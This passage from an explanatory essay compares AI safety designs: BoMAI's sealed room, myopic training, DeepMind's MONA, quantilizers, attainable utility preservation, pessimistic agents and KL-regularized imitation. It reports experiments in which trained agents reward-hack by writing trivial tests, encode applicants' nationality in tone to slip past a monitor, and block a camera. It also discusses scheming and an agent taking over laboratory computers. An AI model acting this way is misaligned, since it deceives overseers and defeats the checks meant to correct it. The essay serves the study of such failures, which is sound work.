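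Cohen replied that a practical version would use a more efficient search, and that its designers would then have to check whether the change had made it unsafe. He also argued that BoMAI would need little computation at first because it would begin with fast, rough models of the world. That argument depended on the early version's penalty for computing time. The published version penalizes memory instead, so its first models will be small but may be very slow.

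Christiano thought the main competitive problem was the quality of BoMAI's answers. Somebody who relied on BoMAI would get advice that looks good, while other people would have AI advisors with fewer restrictions. In a complicated world, he expected the person relying on BoMAI to be "left behind" quickly.

This strengthens the worry that owners will drop the limits. They could do so without seeming reckless. Suppose a company is tired of proposals that fail in testing, so it keeps each episode open until the test results are in. BoMAI would then be rewarded for proposals that succeed instead of ones that seem plausible, and its proposals might well improve. But its reward for the current episode would depend on events outside the room, so it would have an incentive to influence the test and the people who report the result.

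When a commenter raised competition between rival developers, Cohen asked what could solve it besides technical proposals and international treaties, and suggested working on these one at a time. That is a fair answer from someone making a technical proposal. But the treaty would have to prohibit changes like the delayed reward, which are the ones users would have the best commercial reasons to want.

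## Whether training on short episodes produces agents with short-term goals

BoMAI can't have goals for the next episode, because the formula it maximizes contains no rewards from that episode. Developers of large AI systems train a neural network instead of writing such a formula into the system. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's many parameters so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. The network's goals, if it has any, result from this training, and nobody can identify them by reading the code.

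"Myopic" can therefore mean three different things:

- A myopic planner, such as BoMAI, searches for the actions that maximize the current episode's reward.
- Myopic training adjusts a network's behaviour using only rewards from the same episode.
- A network with myopic goals cares only about the current episode.

Training on short episodes might fail to produce short-term goals because long-term influence increases reward through some route the developers overlooked. It might also fail when no such route exists, if the network learns a goal other than reward.

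### How rewards leak from one step to the next

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether agents trained myopically still learn to pursue longer-term goals, using environments simple enough to leave little doubt about the cause. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would increase performance, and "revealed" if the learning algorithm would learn it given enough capacity and training. Myopic training is meant to keep a present incentive hidden, so that the algorithm doesn't learn the behaviour.

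One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did one step earlier:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current step's reward and subtracts 1 from the next step's. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and his co-authors set the training algorithm to count only the current step's reward, so a myopic agent should defect. Agents trained with a standard algorithm almost always defected.

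The result changed when they added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. It ranks learners by their reward at the last step of the interval, when one that always cooperates gets 0 and one that always defects gets −0.5, so it copies the cooperator. Each learner's training still doesn't account for future reward, but selection among learners favours those that gave up immediate reward for later reward. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often learned to cooperate.

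Agents can act as if they valued future rewards even without selection. Krueger and his co-authors also tried Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience, and again gave future rewards no weight. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets a reward of −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperation can look about as good as defection.

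Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. It reduced cooperation to nearly the normal level, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of a news recommender, which could improve its accuracy by changing its readers' interests or by driving away readers who were hard to predict. Recommenders selected by population-based training changed their readers faster than the others.

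These are toy problems, designed so that exploiting the leak increases reward. They show that a zero weight on future rewards doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not how often large systems would have the same problem. But ordinary product development involves similar selection. Suppose a company trains a chatbot only on ratings of single conversations, runs several versions for six months, and builds the next model from the version with the most satisfied users. This favours versions that make their users easier to satisfy later, even though no training run counted later conversations. The theorems about BoMAI don't cover this either, because they concern one agent, not owners who run many versions and keep those with the best long-run results.

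### Goals that the rewards do not settle

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that reward need not become a trained agent's goal. The usual training algorithms use reward to determine how to change the network after it acts. A network rewarded for working code might end up with reward as its goal, with working code as its goal, or with just a collection of habits that produce working code.

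This weakens the case that a trained system will hijack its reward, since the arguments about AIXI apply to an agent that maximizes reward by definition. It also weakens the case for myopic training, because a trained system might not adopt reward as its goal, and its goals could then extend beyond the episode even when reward is limited to it.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an especially worrying possibility that Carlsmith calls scheming, in which an AI performs well in training in order to gain power later. Scheming requires a goal that extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit developers naturally have in mind, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training pushes the network to get results. In the prisoner's dilemma with population-based training, the intuitive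 episode was a single step, but the incentivized one was longer. Developers who call their training myopic therefore need to check how long the incentivized episode is.

A network's goals could extend even further than that. Carlsmith describes two sources of such goals. A network might acquire one for reasons unrelated to its training score. For example, it might learn to want better medicines, whether or not they are discovered before the episode ends. Or training might produce a long-term goal because a network with such a goal tries hard to score well so that it can pursue the goal later.

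Carlsmith thinks that good performance in training might well help an AI gain power. If it does, a very wide variety of goals would motivate good performance, and a schemer could earn the same scores as a network that cares only about the episode. BoMAI has a similar problem with Entered and Stored, the two world-models that predict the same rewards as long as nobody tampers with the computer's memory. Cohen's team wrote a preference for one of them into the prior. But which of the equally scoring goals a trained network learns depends on what the training process happens to favour, and developers have no setting like $\beta$ to control that.

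Short episodes may also do little to prevent long-term goals if they teach long-term planning. Carlsmith thinks training models to pursue long-term goals makes beyond-episode goals more likely, whether developers use long episodes or short ones designed to induce long-term optimization. Suppose a network writes investment plans, and an expert immediately grades each one on how well it would serve a client over thirty years. Every episode ends within minutes, but the training rewards skill at influencing outcomes decades away.

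### Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

Google DeepMind's MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) deliberately uses this combination of short episodes and long-term evaluation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to maximize only the reward for their next step, while an overseer rewarded steps that seemed useful for the future.

The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work together. Tampering with a sensor is an example, because the tampering earns nothing until the agent exploits it. An ordinary reinforcement learner can discover such strategies because, at each step $i$, it looks for the policy with the highest expected total

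$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\cdots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The terms after the first give the agent credit now for everything that its action makes possible later. MONA removes those terms and puts an approval term in their place:

$$r^I_i+r^A_i$$

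The instantaneous reward $r^I$ is for what the step itself achieves. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without looking at what the action led to, so tampering with sensors brings no reward unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

Farquhar and his co-authors analyse the incentives with causal diagrams like those Cohen's team used for the sealed room. At each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current situation, reward and approval, but not later situations or rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of them.

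Both designs fix the reward before the consequences that matter can influence it. In BoMAI, the door to the room stays shut until the rewards have been given. A MONA agent may act directly on the world, but its overseer gives approval without waiting to see the results. This is more practical but offers weaker protection, because an agent that can affect the overseer before the approval is given has an incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise keeping each step safely smaller than an agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous, though they add that nobody knows how small that is for strongly superhuman systems.

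### What the experiments found

The MONA team compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the language-model experiments, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from later steps counted towards earlier steps.

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved each programming problem in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness. The code earned reward for the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

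The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose thorough tests would score 0.9 and lead to code that passes 70% of them, while trivial tests would score 0.8 and let any code pass. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the total reward, which is 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 for thorough tests and 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 for trivial ones, so it writes trivial tests. A MONA agent writes thorough tests because it considers only the score for the tests themselves.

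The ordinary agents learned to cheat. After about 500 training steps, one of them answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then writing code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less of the reward measured in training but did better on high-quality tests they had never seen.

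Filan (2025), who interviewed David Lindner, a MONA researcher, for the podcast AXRP, questioned how much of this success came from MONA itself. If a trivial test is correct, it should score as well as a thorough one, so a MONA agent would have no reason to avoid it. Lindner replied that the model scoring the tests probably also gave higher scores to more comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. His team did not run an experiment that rewarded correctness alone. He considered the imperfect scorer a fair stand-in for a person who can't evaluate the tests properly but finds ten identical ones odd. That comparison is reasonable, but it means the result depends on an overseer who slightly prefers thorough tests.

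In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based only on the summary. A second model checked for references to nationality. The correct answer matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and their nationality in every case. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

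The ordinary agents exceeded this limit while hardly ever triggering the monitor. They had learned to describe applicants of one nationality more negatively than otherwise identical applicants of the other, and to use that tone when making the decision. When the researchers switched only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' performance fell sharply. The MONA agents scored close to 0.4, and the switch didn't affect them.

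The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agents to hide their reasoning. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged references to nationality, and the agents still encoded nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that training on outcomes can produce hidden signals, but it is weak evidence that the monitor caused them.

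The third environment was a small grid, four cells by four in most experiments, where an agent pushed boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push in both. Each box added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so pushing in one box in ten steps would earn 0.9, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 25 steps would earn 1.75. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while MONA agents pushed in a single box. MONA training also trained the behavior out of an agent that already blocked the camera, so the method did more than steer exploration away from the hack.

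In this environment, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. Some experiments added random noise to the approval to imitate a less perceptive overseer. More noise made the one-step agents less competent, but planning a few more steps ahead could compensate without bringing back the hack. Real overseers also make systematic mistakes, which an agent can learn to exploit.

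Farquhar and his co-authors also report an environment that they left out of the main comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent. The successful demonstrations all used small environments designed to reward a particular hack, and the language-model tasks had only two steps.

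### When the overseer looks at the results

MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the team passed each summary to a separate model that was not being trained, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval for the summary. Although each agent still optimized only a single step, it learned to convey nationality through tone because the other model responded to the tone.

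The researchers describe a range of possible overseers. At the cautious end, the overseer approves a step only if they could complete the task from there themselves. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues. At the other extreme, the overseer waits for the real outcome and calculates approval from it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Asking better forecasters can also backfire. Traders in a prediction market might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable.

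Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA agents will, almost by definition, get less reward than ordinary ones, because they aren't trained on outcomes. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because human overseers wouldn't have approved it. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring and fixing individual problems was still adequate.

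The loss in performance is not always large, however. Farquhar and his co-authors prove that if the approval equals the future reward that an expert would earn, a perfectly optimized MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. This resembles the theorem that BoMAI eventually matches its mentor. An agent can outperform the expert by choosing a better step each time, even if it never plans more than one step ahead. But the proof assumes exact approvals, which no human overseer could provide.

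The MONA paper doesn't claim that MONA rules out multi-step hacks. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and then be in a position to profit from it. A longer horizon also doesn't always produce more reward. In one small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The paper describes stumbling on a hack as much less dangerous than searching for one, which is plausible, but it gives no theorem that bounds the risk.

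### Can a short-sighted agent do long-sighted work?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher writing as evhub, argued in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021) that an agent can be both myopic and very capable. He was looking for a simple kind of agent that could do everything people want from advanced AI without having a reason to deceive them. His best guess was an agent that cares only about its next action, not about that action's consequences.

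His main example is an agent whose only goal is to give the answer that HCH would give. HCH is a hypothetical arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. If HCH would plan decades ahead, the agent has to work out that plan, but only to get the answer right. Its goal doesn't depend on whether anyone carries out the plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the work itself requires far-sightedness. A machine that designs a working nanosystem, a system of molecular devices, has to choose a design based on what the system will do over hours and days. In his view, this remains true even if the designer's parts are described as myopic. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, compared this to a conservation law: if an AI's plans reliably bring about specific distant results, the AI must have reasoned about distant results. Yudkowsky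 endorsed this summary. Hubinger did too, since he had claimed only that his agent could reason about the long term without having long-term goals.

BoMAI's design supports him on this narrow point. BoMAI could propose a twenty-year research programme because the operator would reward a good one, yet its goals would not extend past the moment the door opens. An agent can therefore reason about the long term without having long-term goals, at least if someone has written down its objective. The drawback is that BoMAI's proposal only has to be good enough to convince the operator.

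It is harder to say whether training would produce such an agent. A commenter called dxu, trying to represent Yudkowsky's position, argued that deception comes from the same kind of reasoning that makes an agent effective, so an imitator good enough to be useful would also be good enough to deceive. Hubinger answered that the agent should imitate something that isn't deceptive. That requires finding a process that is both powerful and honest, which dxu doubted would be easy. Yudkowsky expected imperfect copies of a trustworthy person to become lethal if people used them for vast amounts of work.

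TekhneMakre argued that an agent that understands distant consequences well enough to plan for them will, by default, develop goals about them. Hubinger replied, "Agree by default but not by necessity." Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, asked why a system trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce an agent with some other goal that happened to fit the training.

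In his plan, developers would use tools for looking inside a network to check that it belonged to the myopic class early in training, before it was capable of deception. They would then keep it in that class. He guessed that building these tools would be the hardest part. So even in defending capable myopic agents, he didn't claim that short episodes are enough to produce them.

### Whether approval brings the long term back

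Ngo raised a different objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. Suppose an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a person scores each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. The AI's opening paragraph sets up a book of pro-AI propaganda. If the person imagines that book and finds it persuasive, or expects it to sell well, they will give the opening a high score. Training then rewards the AI for beginning a long manipulation, even though the AI is optimizing only one paragraph at a time.

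The mathematics supports part of this objection. Let $M(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in situation $s$, and suppose the action leads to situation $s'$. A developer could define an ordinary reward by

$$R(s,a)=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

An agent that maximizes this reward over the long term ranks actions in the same order as the myopic agent. For example, suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next situation has an approval of 4, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The reward is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Adding the discounted value of the next situation, 3.6, gives 5 again. So myopic training could favour any behaviour that ordinary training could, if the overseer approved of it, and MONA's safety has to come from what overseers approve of in practice.

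In the interview, Lindner argued that overseers can be expected to approve of the right things because the first steps of a hack usually look strange, and so tend to score lower than honest work even if the overseer doesn't recognize the hack. He conceded that a superhuman AI might find ways to make a bad strategy look good, but said that the training doesn't encourage this. The incentive analysis in *MONA* is less reassuring, because it finds that the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself. A step that makes a bad plan look good is a single-step hack, which MONA isn't designed to prevent.

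MONA's safety and usefulness both depend on how well the overseer can predict. An overseer with only a rough idea of how the book will continue can't fall for arguments they haven't imagined. But they can't see the value of a chemical synthesis whose odd first step makes sense only because of the twelfth. If they use powerful forecasting tools to approve such steps, they may also predict persuasive falsehoods in enough detail to believe them. MONA is therefore most promising for work that people can evaluate one step at a time but couldn't do as well themselves, and least promising for the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind.

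### What is left of BoMAI's guarantees

If developers put a trained network in BoMAI's sealed room and rewarded it only within episodes, the room would constrain the network as it does BoMAI. As long as nothing leaked between episodes, training would never reward the network for gaining outside power. This is an advantage over training an agent on tasks in the open world, where such power might increase its reward.

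The safety argument starts from the claim that the agent selects actions only to maximize the current episode's reward. With a trained network, this claim would be a guess about what the network had learned, rather than true by definition. Neither a good training record nor the experiments with MONA could establish it.

The theorems about learning don't apply to standard neural networks either. They require an agent that assigns a weight to each hypothesis in a list that includes the true one, and updates these weights by Bayes' rule. A standard neural network has no such list, so developers can't calculate the expected information gain that determines when BoMAI calls its mentor. They could substitute a rougher measure of uncertainty, but the proof that calls become rare and predictions become accurate wouldn't apply to it.

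Eventual Benignity, the theorem that BoMAI's world-model will probably stop giving it reasons to interfere with the outside world, also no longer applies, because it requires a world-model whose memory use can be measured and penalized separately from the rest of the agent. In a trained network, knowledge about the world, habits and goals may all share the same parameters. A smaller network would have less capacity for all of them, including the knowledge that makes it useful.

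If the network's only goal turned out to be the current episode's reward, and it correctly believed that nothing outside the room could change that reward, the room would remove its reasons to seek outside power, as it does for BoMAI. If the network had longer-term goals, the room would only delay it, as it would delay AIXI.

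## Other ways of limiting what an agent seeks

BoMAI's sealed room and short episodes leave the agent with nothing to gain outside the room. Other researchers, and Cohen in later work, have tried limiting other things, such as how unusual an agent's actions can be or how much power it can gain. These designs don't rely on a sealed room, and some of their guarantees hold from the first action.

Suppose a research team asks each system for a drug candidate against a resistant bacterium. BoMAI outputs the proposal it predicts the operator will score highest, whether or not the drug would work.

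### Choosing from the best of what people would do

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers as an alternative to maximizers, which look for the best action. MIRI's 2015 announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market and which gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the proposals that experienced chemists would write. It ranks them by a utility function and picks one at random from the best fraction $q$. With $q=0.01$, the team could collect 1,000 proposals from chemists, score them by computer and choose at random among the top ten.

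This limits how much more often the system takes any action than the chemists would. Since it keeps a fraction $q$ of the distribution $D$, no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected harm under the quantilizer $Q$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q}[c(a)]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[c(a)]$$

If one in a million proposals from chemists would cause a disaster, the risk with $q=0.01$ is at most one in 10,000. The bound holds from the first proposal, and nobody has to say in advance what the disaster might be.

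The distribution has to be safe to begin with. *When to use quantilization* explains that this can be a reasonable assumption because a teacher may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. If the scoring rewards a common mistake, the bound doesn't help. Suppose 1% of the chemists' proposals describe a toxic compound that the software wrongly scores as unusually effective. These proposals make up the top 1%, so the quantilizer always picks one of them. The harm is exactly 100 times the baseline, as the bound allows.

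The cap applies to good ideas too. If one chemist in a million would think of a breakthrough, the quantilizer proposes it at most once in 10,000 requests. The team could make rare ideas more likely by lowering $q$, but that raises the limit on harm by the same factor.

Quantilizing each decision separately is not enough for long tasks, because the increases in probability multiply. If a system makes ten decisions in a row with $q=0.01$ for each, a particular sequence can become $100^{10}$ times as likely as it was before quantilizing. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions in environments with finitely many states, and gives an algorithm that computes the policy in polynomial time. The algorithm doesn't provide a way to build a quantilizer from a neural network. In a comment exchange on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, one proponent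 of training risk-averse AIs called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

### Penalizing changes in power

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method by Alex Turner and colleagues, targets power directly. The designers give the agent a goal, such as making widgets, that doesn't mention everything it shouldn't break. As Turner explained to Filan in a 2021 interview, AUP then subtracts a penalty for changing the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. In the first experiments, these other goals were randomly generated reward functions.

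With $n$ other goals, the adjusted reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ has roughly the form

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could achieve goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Power helps with most goals, so gaining it changes many of these values. The penalty applies to decreases in the values as well as increases.

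Suppose that printing an honest drug proposal earns 0.7 and changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals by 0.01 on average. Taking over the laboratory's computers would earn 0.95 but change that ability by 0.4. Doing nothing earns 0. The result depends on $\lambda$, which the designers choose:

| λ | Honest proposal | Takeover | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.695 | 0.75 | Takes over the computers |
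| 1 | 0.69 | 0.55 | Prints the proposal |
| 100 | −0.3 | −39.05 | Nothing |

The penalty applies from the first action, but it works only if the agent can estimate these abilities accurately, including for actions it has never tried. AUP also has no theorem like BoMAI's for arbitrary computable environments.

A clever agent might also find ways around the penalty. It could have people build a second system that supplies it with reward and holds the agent's ability to achieve the other goals constant. The measured change would then be close to zero even if the second system took over the world.

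One variant penalizes only changes in the agent's ability to earn its own reward, so it also fails to prevent harm that requires no power. It would penalize the agent for reading chemistry papers, which would make the agent more capable, but not for proposing a compound that later poisoned thousands of people if their deaths didn't affect its future reward.

AUP also came up in a dispute about what was new in BoMAI. In the conference abstract, Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI the first algorithm they know of for asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence, and they present it as an exception to the Instrumental Convergence Thesis. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* had objected that the early version's conclusion seemed false, because AUP was already a reward maximizer that didn't behave this way.

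Cohen replied that AUP seemed "really promising", but that he had meant only algorithms "proven generally intelligent". He listed AIXI and a few other Bayesian agents with very large sets of world-models. The reply is fair, since nobody had proved that an AUP agent would match a human mentor at any task people chose to reward. But it makes the claim narrow. BoMAI was the first of a small family of idealized agents to come with such a proof, but people had already designed other reward maximizers to avoid seeking power.

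### Planning for the worst plausible model

BoMAI plans with only one world-model. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many world-models and plans for the worst of them.

The agent takes its most probable world-models, in order, until together they have more than a fraction $\beta$ of the posterior weight. (This $\beta$ measures pessimism and has nothing to do with BoMAI's memory penalty. Here, values closer to 1 are safer.) It then chooses the policy with the best worst case:

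$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu$$

Entered and Stored, the two models that disagreed about tampering with the computer's memory, show the difference. If Stored has twice the weight of Entered, BoMAI plans with Stored and prints the strange text that leads to tampering. An agent with $\beta=0.95$ has to consider both models. Its worst-case value is 0.2 for the strange text and 0.7 for the honest proposal, so it prints the proposal.

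Cohen and Hutter make the same argument about two models, one in which reward is whatever someone types at a keyboard and one in which it is the operators' satisfaction. They call the argument informal, and it works only if the harmless model has enough weight to be in the set. If Stored were a million times as probable as Entered, $\beta$ would have to be above about 0.999999 for the set to include Entered.

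Their safety theorem doesn't depend on this example. Let $E$ be some event that has never happened, such as the release of a nerve agent, and suppose it is simple enough to compute that a world-model can check for it at every step. Among the agent's hypotheses is then a doomsday version of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and predicts a reward of zero forever after. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no evidence can count against the doomsday version relative to the truth. If it is in the agent's set, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to its mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

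$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true model, and $c_E$ is the weight of the doomsday version relative to it. This guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime, whereas BoMAI's theorem allows any finite number of dangerous episodes. A corollary is that, with the same probability, causing the event isn't even useful to the agent by its own pessimistic standard. The agent is therefore close to unambitious, and it doesn't need a sealed room.

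The designers don't need to describe the event, but they must choose $\beta$ without knowing $c_E$ or $w(\mu)$. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period in which the mentor chooses every action would raise the weight of the true model. It would not raise $c_E$, which depends on how complicated the event is.

Suppose the true model has reached a weight of 0.5 and that each extra bit in a program halves its weight. If it takes 20 bits to specify the release of a nerve agent, then $\beta=1-2^{-30}$ keeps the risk to about 0.2%. A particular new drug molecule might take 300 bits to specify. The bound doesn't limit the probability of an event that complex, so the theorem allows the agent to propose the drug, but it also allows the agent to cause a catastrophe that takes 300 bits to specify.

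The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor once proposed a compound that turned out to be toxic, proposing toxic compounds has a precedent, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent needs its mentor's help to learn. Before each action, it samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. It defers to the mentor if this amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero and that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Both results hold only in the limit, as they do for BoMAI.

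The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. For real tasks, Cohen and Hutter suggest asking how often people miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. They "hesitantly" answer that this happens very often, and a 99% pessimistic agent could use those patterns in its drug proposals. But nobody can run the agent with a realistic set of world-models.

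### Imitating people and staying close to the imitation

A system that only imitates a chemist has no reward to pursue. When asked for a drug candidate, it writes what the chemist would probably write. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitators would likely not cause human extinction, and answer six arguments to the contrary. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine inside the imitator, similar to the simulated reasoners that worried BoMAI's critics.

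Imitation also limits how useful the system can be. Cohen commented under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that "vanilla imitation learning isn't competitive". A system that imitates a chemist would be no more likely than the chemist to discover a drug.

An imitator can still go wrong when it doesn't know what the chemist would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, describes an imitator that asks for help in such cases. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. Suppose two models remain:

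| Candidate | First model | Second model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, so it asks the chemist with the remaining probability of 0.3. It never proposes candidate C by itself, because one of the models predicts that the chemist would never propose it.

As long as the true model of the chemist is in the set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the chemist is to take it. The designers can make it as likely as they like that the true model always stays in the set, so this guarantee also holds from the start. Requests for help become rare because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum. The theory assumes that an action has the same consequences whoever chose it. If doctors trusted a machine's proposals more than a chemist's, the same text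 could have different consequences.

To build a model that does more than imitate people, developers can train it to predict human text, then train it further for reward while penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which BoMAI's rule for calling the mentor also uses. Here, it is the amount of evidence an observer would expect to gather that the new policy, not the old one, was choosing the actions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote that all leading language models used this method, and showed that it can fail.

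The penalty measures how far the system diverges from an imitation of the chemist. Measuring divergence from the real chemist would be more reassuring, because the penalty would then be infinite if the system did something the chemist would never do. Suppose the chemist would never propose a certain poison, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 0.001. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and so incurs no penalty, even though its divergence from the chemist is infinite.

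The 2024 paper's main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, $\xi$, that considers every computable hypothesis about the person. Take any event $E$ that has never happened before, such as the first request that mentions a newly discovered bacterium. Once it happens, there is a policy with nearly the highest possible expected utility whose divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most about

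$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

The $K$ of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. $U$ is the utility function, and $d$ is a small constant. The third term accounts for a number the program needs to search for a policy worth more than $v$.

For every hypothesis about the chemist, there is another that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then has the chemist switch to maximizing reward. No evidence from before $E$ can distinguish the two. Written as a program, the second hypothesis is longer by only the number of bits in the formula for $E$. If that number is 20, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of about one in a million, and an agent with a budget of 20 bits can make the switch with certainty. If maximizing reward requires taking control of it, the agent can do that, even though no chemist ever would.

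A 0.01-quantilizer whose trusted distribution was the same imitator could raise the chance of the switch only to about one in 10,000. A tight limit therefore still protects people, but allows little improvement on the imitator.

More training data barely helps. The bound doesn't depend on the amount of data, so more data protects only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen. The complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

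They also ran an experiment in which the language model Mixtral played a teacher and another copy of it played a student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, giving an empty reply a neutral 0.5, and the teacher received this score as its reward. The researchers set a fixed limit on each teacher's total divergence in a conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the teachers learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. They used most of the budget in the first few replies, and staying silent after that used little. With 10 nats, they did this less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain something that the original model would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Another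 language model, comparing transcripts, rated the original teacher above the 20-nat one in 89% of cases.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that behaviour can change a lot while the divergence stays small, provided that the new behaviour is simple. But Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator, and the trained teachers were far too weak to take control of anything. Silence is also simple in itself, whereas the dangerous policy in the theorem is simple because a short program can search for it.

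As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the imitator that asks for help. Since that imitator is never more likely than the chemist to take an action, a policy within the budget for the imitator is also within it for the chemist. They describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Sometimes no action will fit the budget, and the agent will have to ask for help. It might also miss inhuman but excellent ideas, much as MONA does when its overseer can't see their value. Nobody has a practical version of this imitator, so the remedy is untested.

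### Predicting without acting

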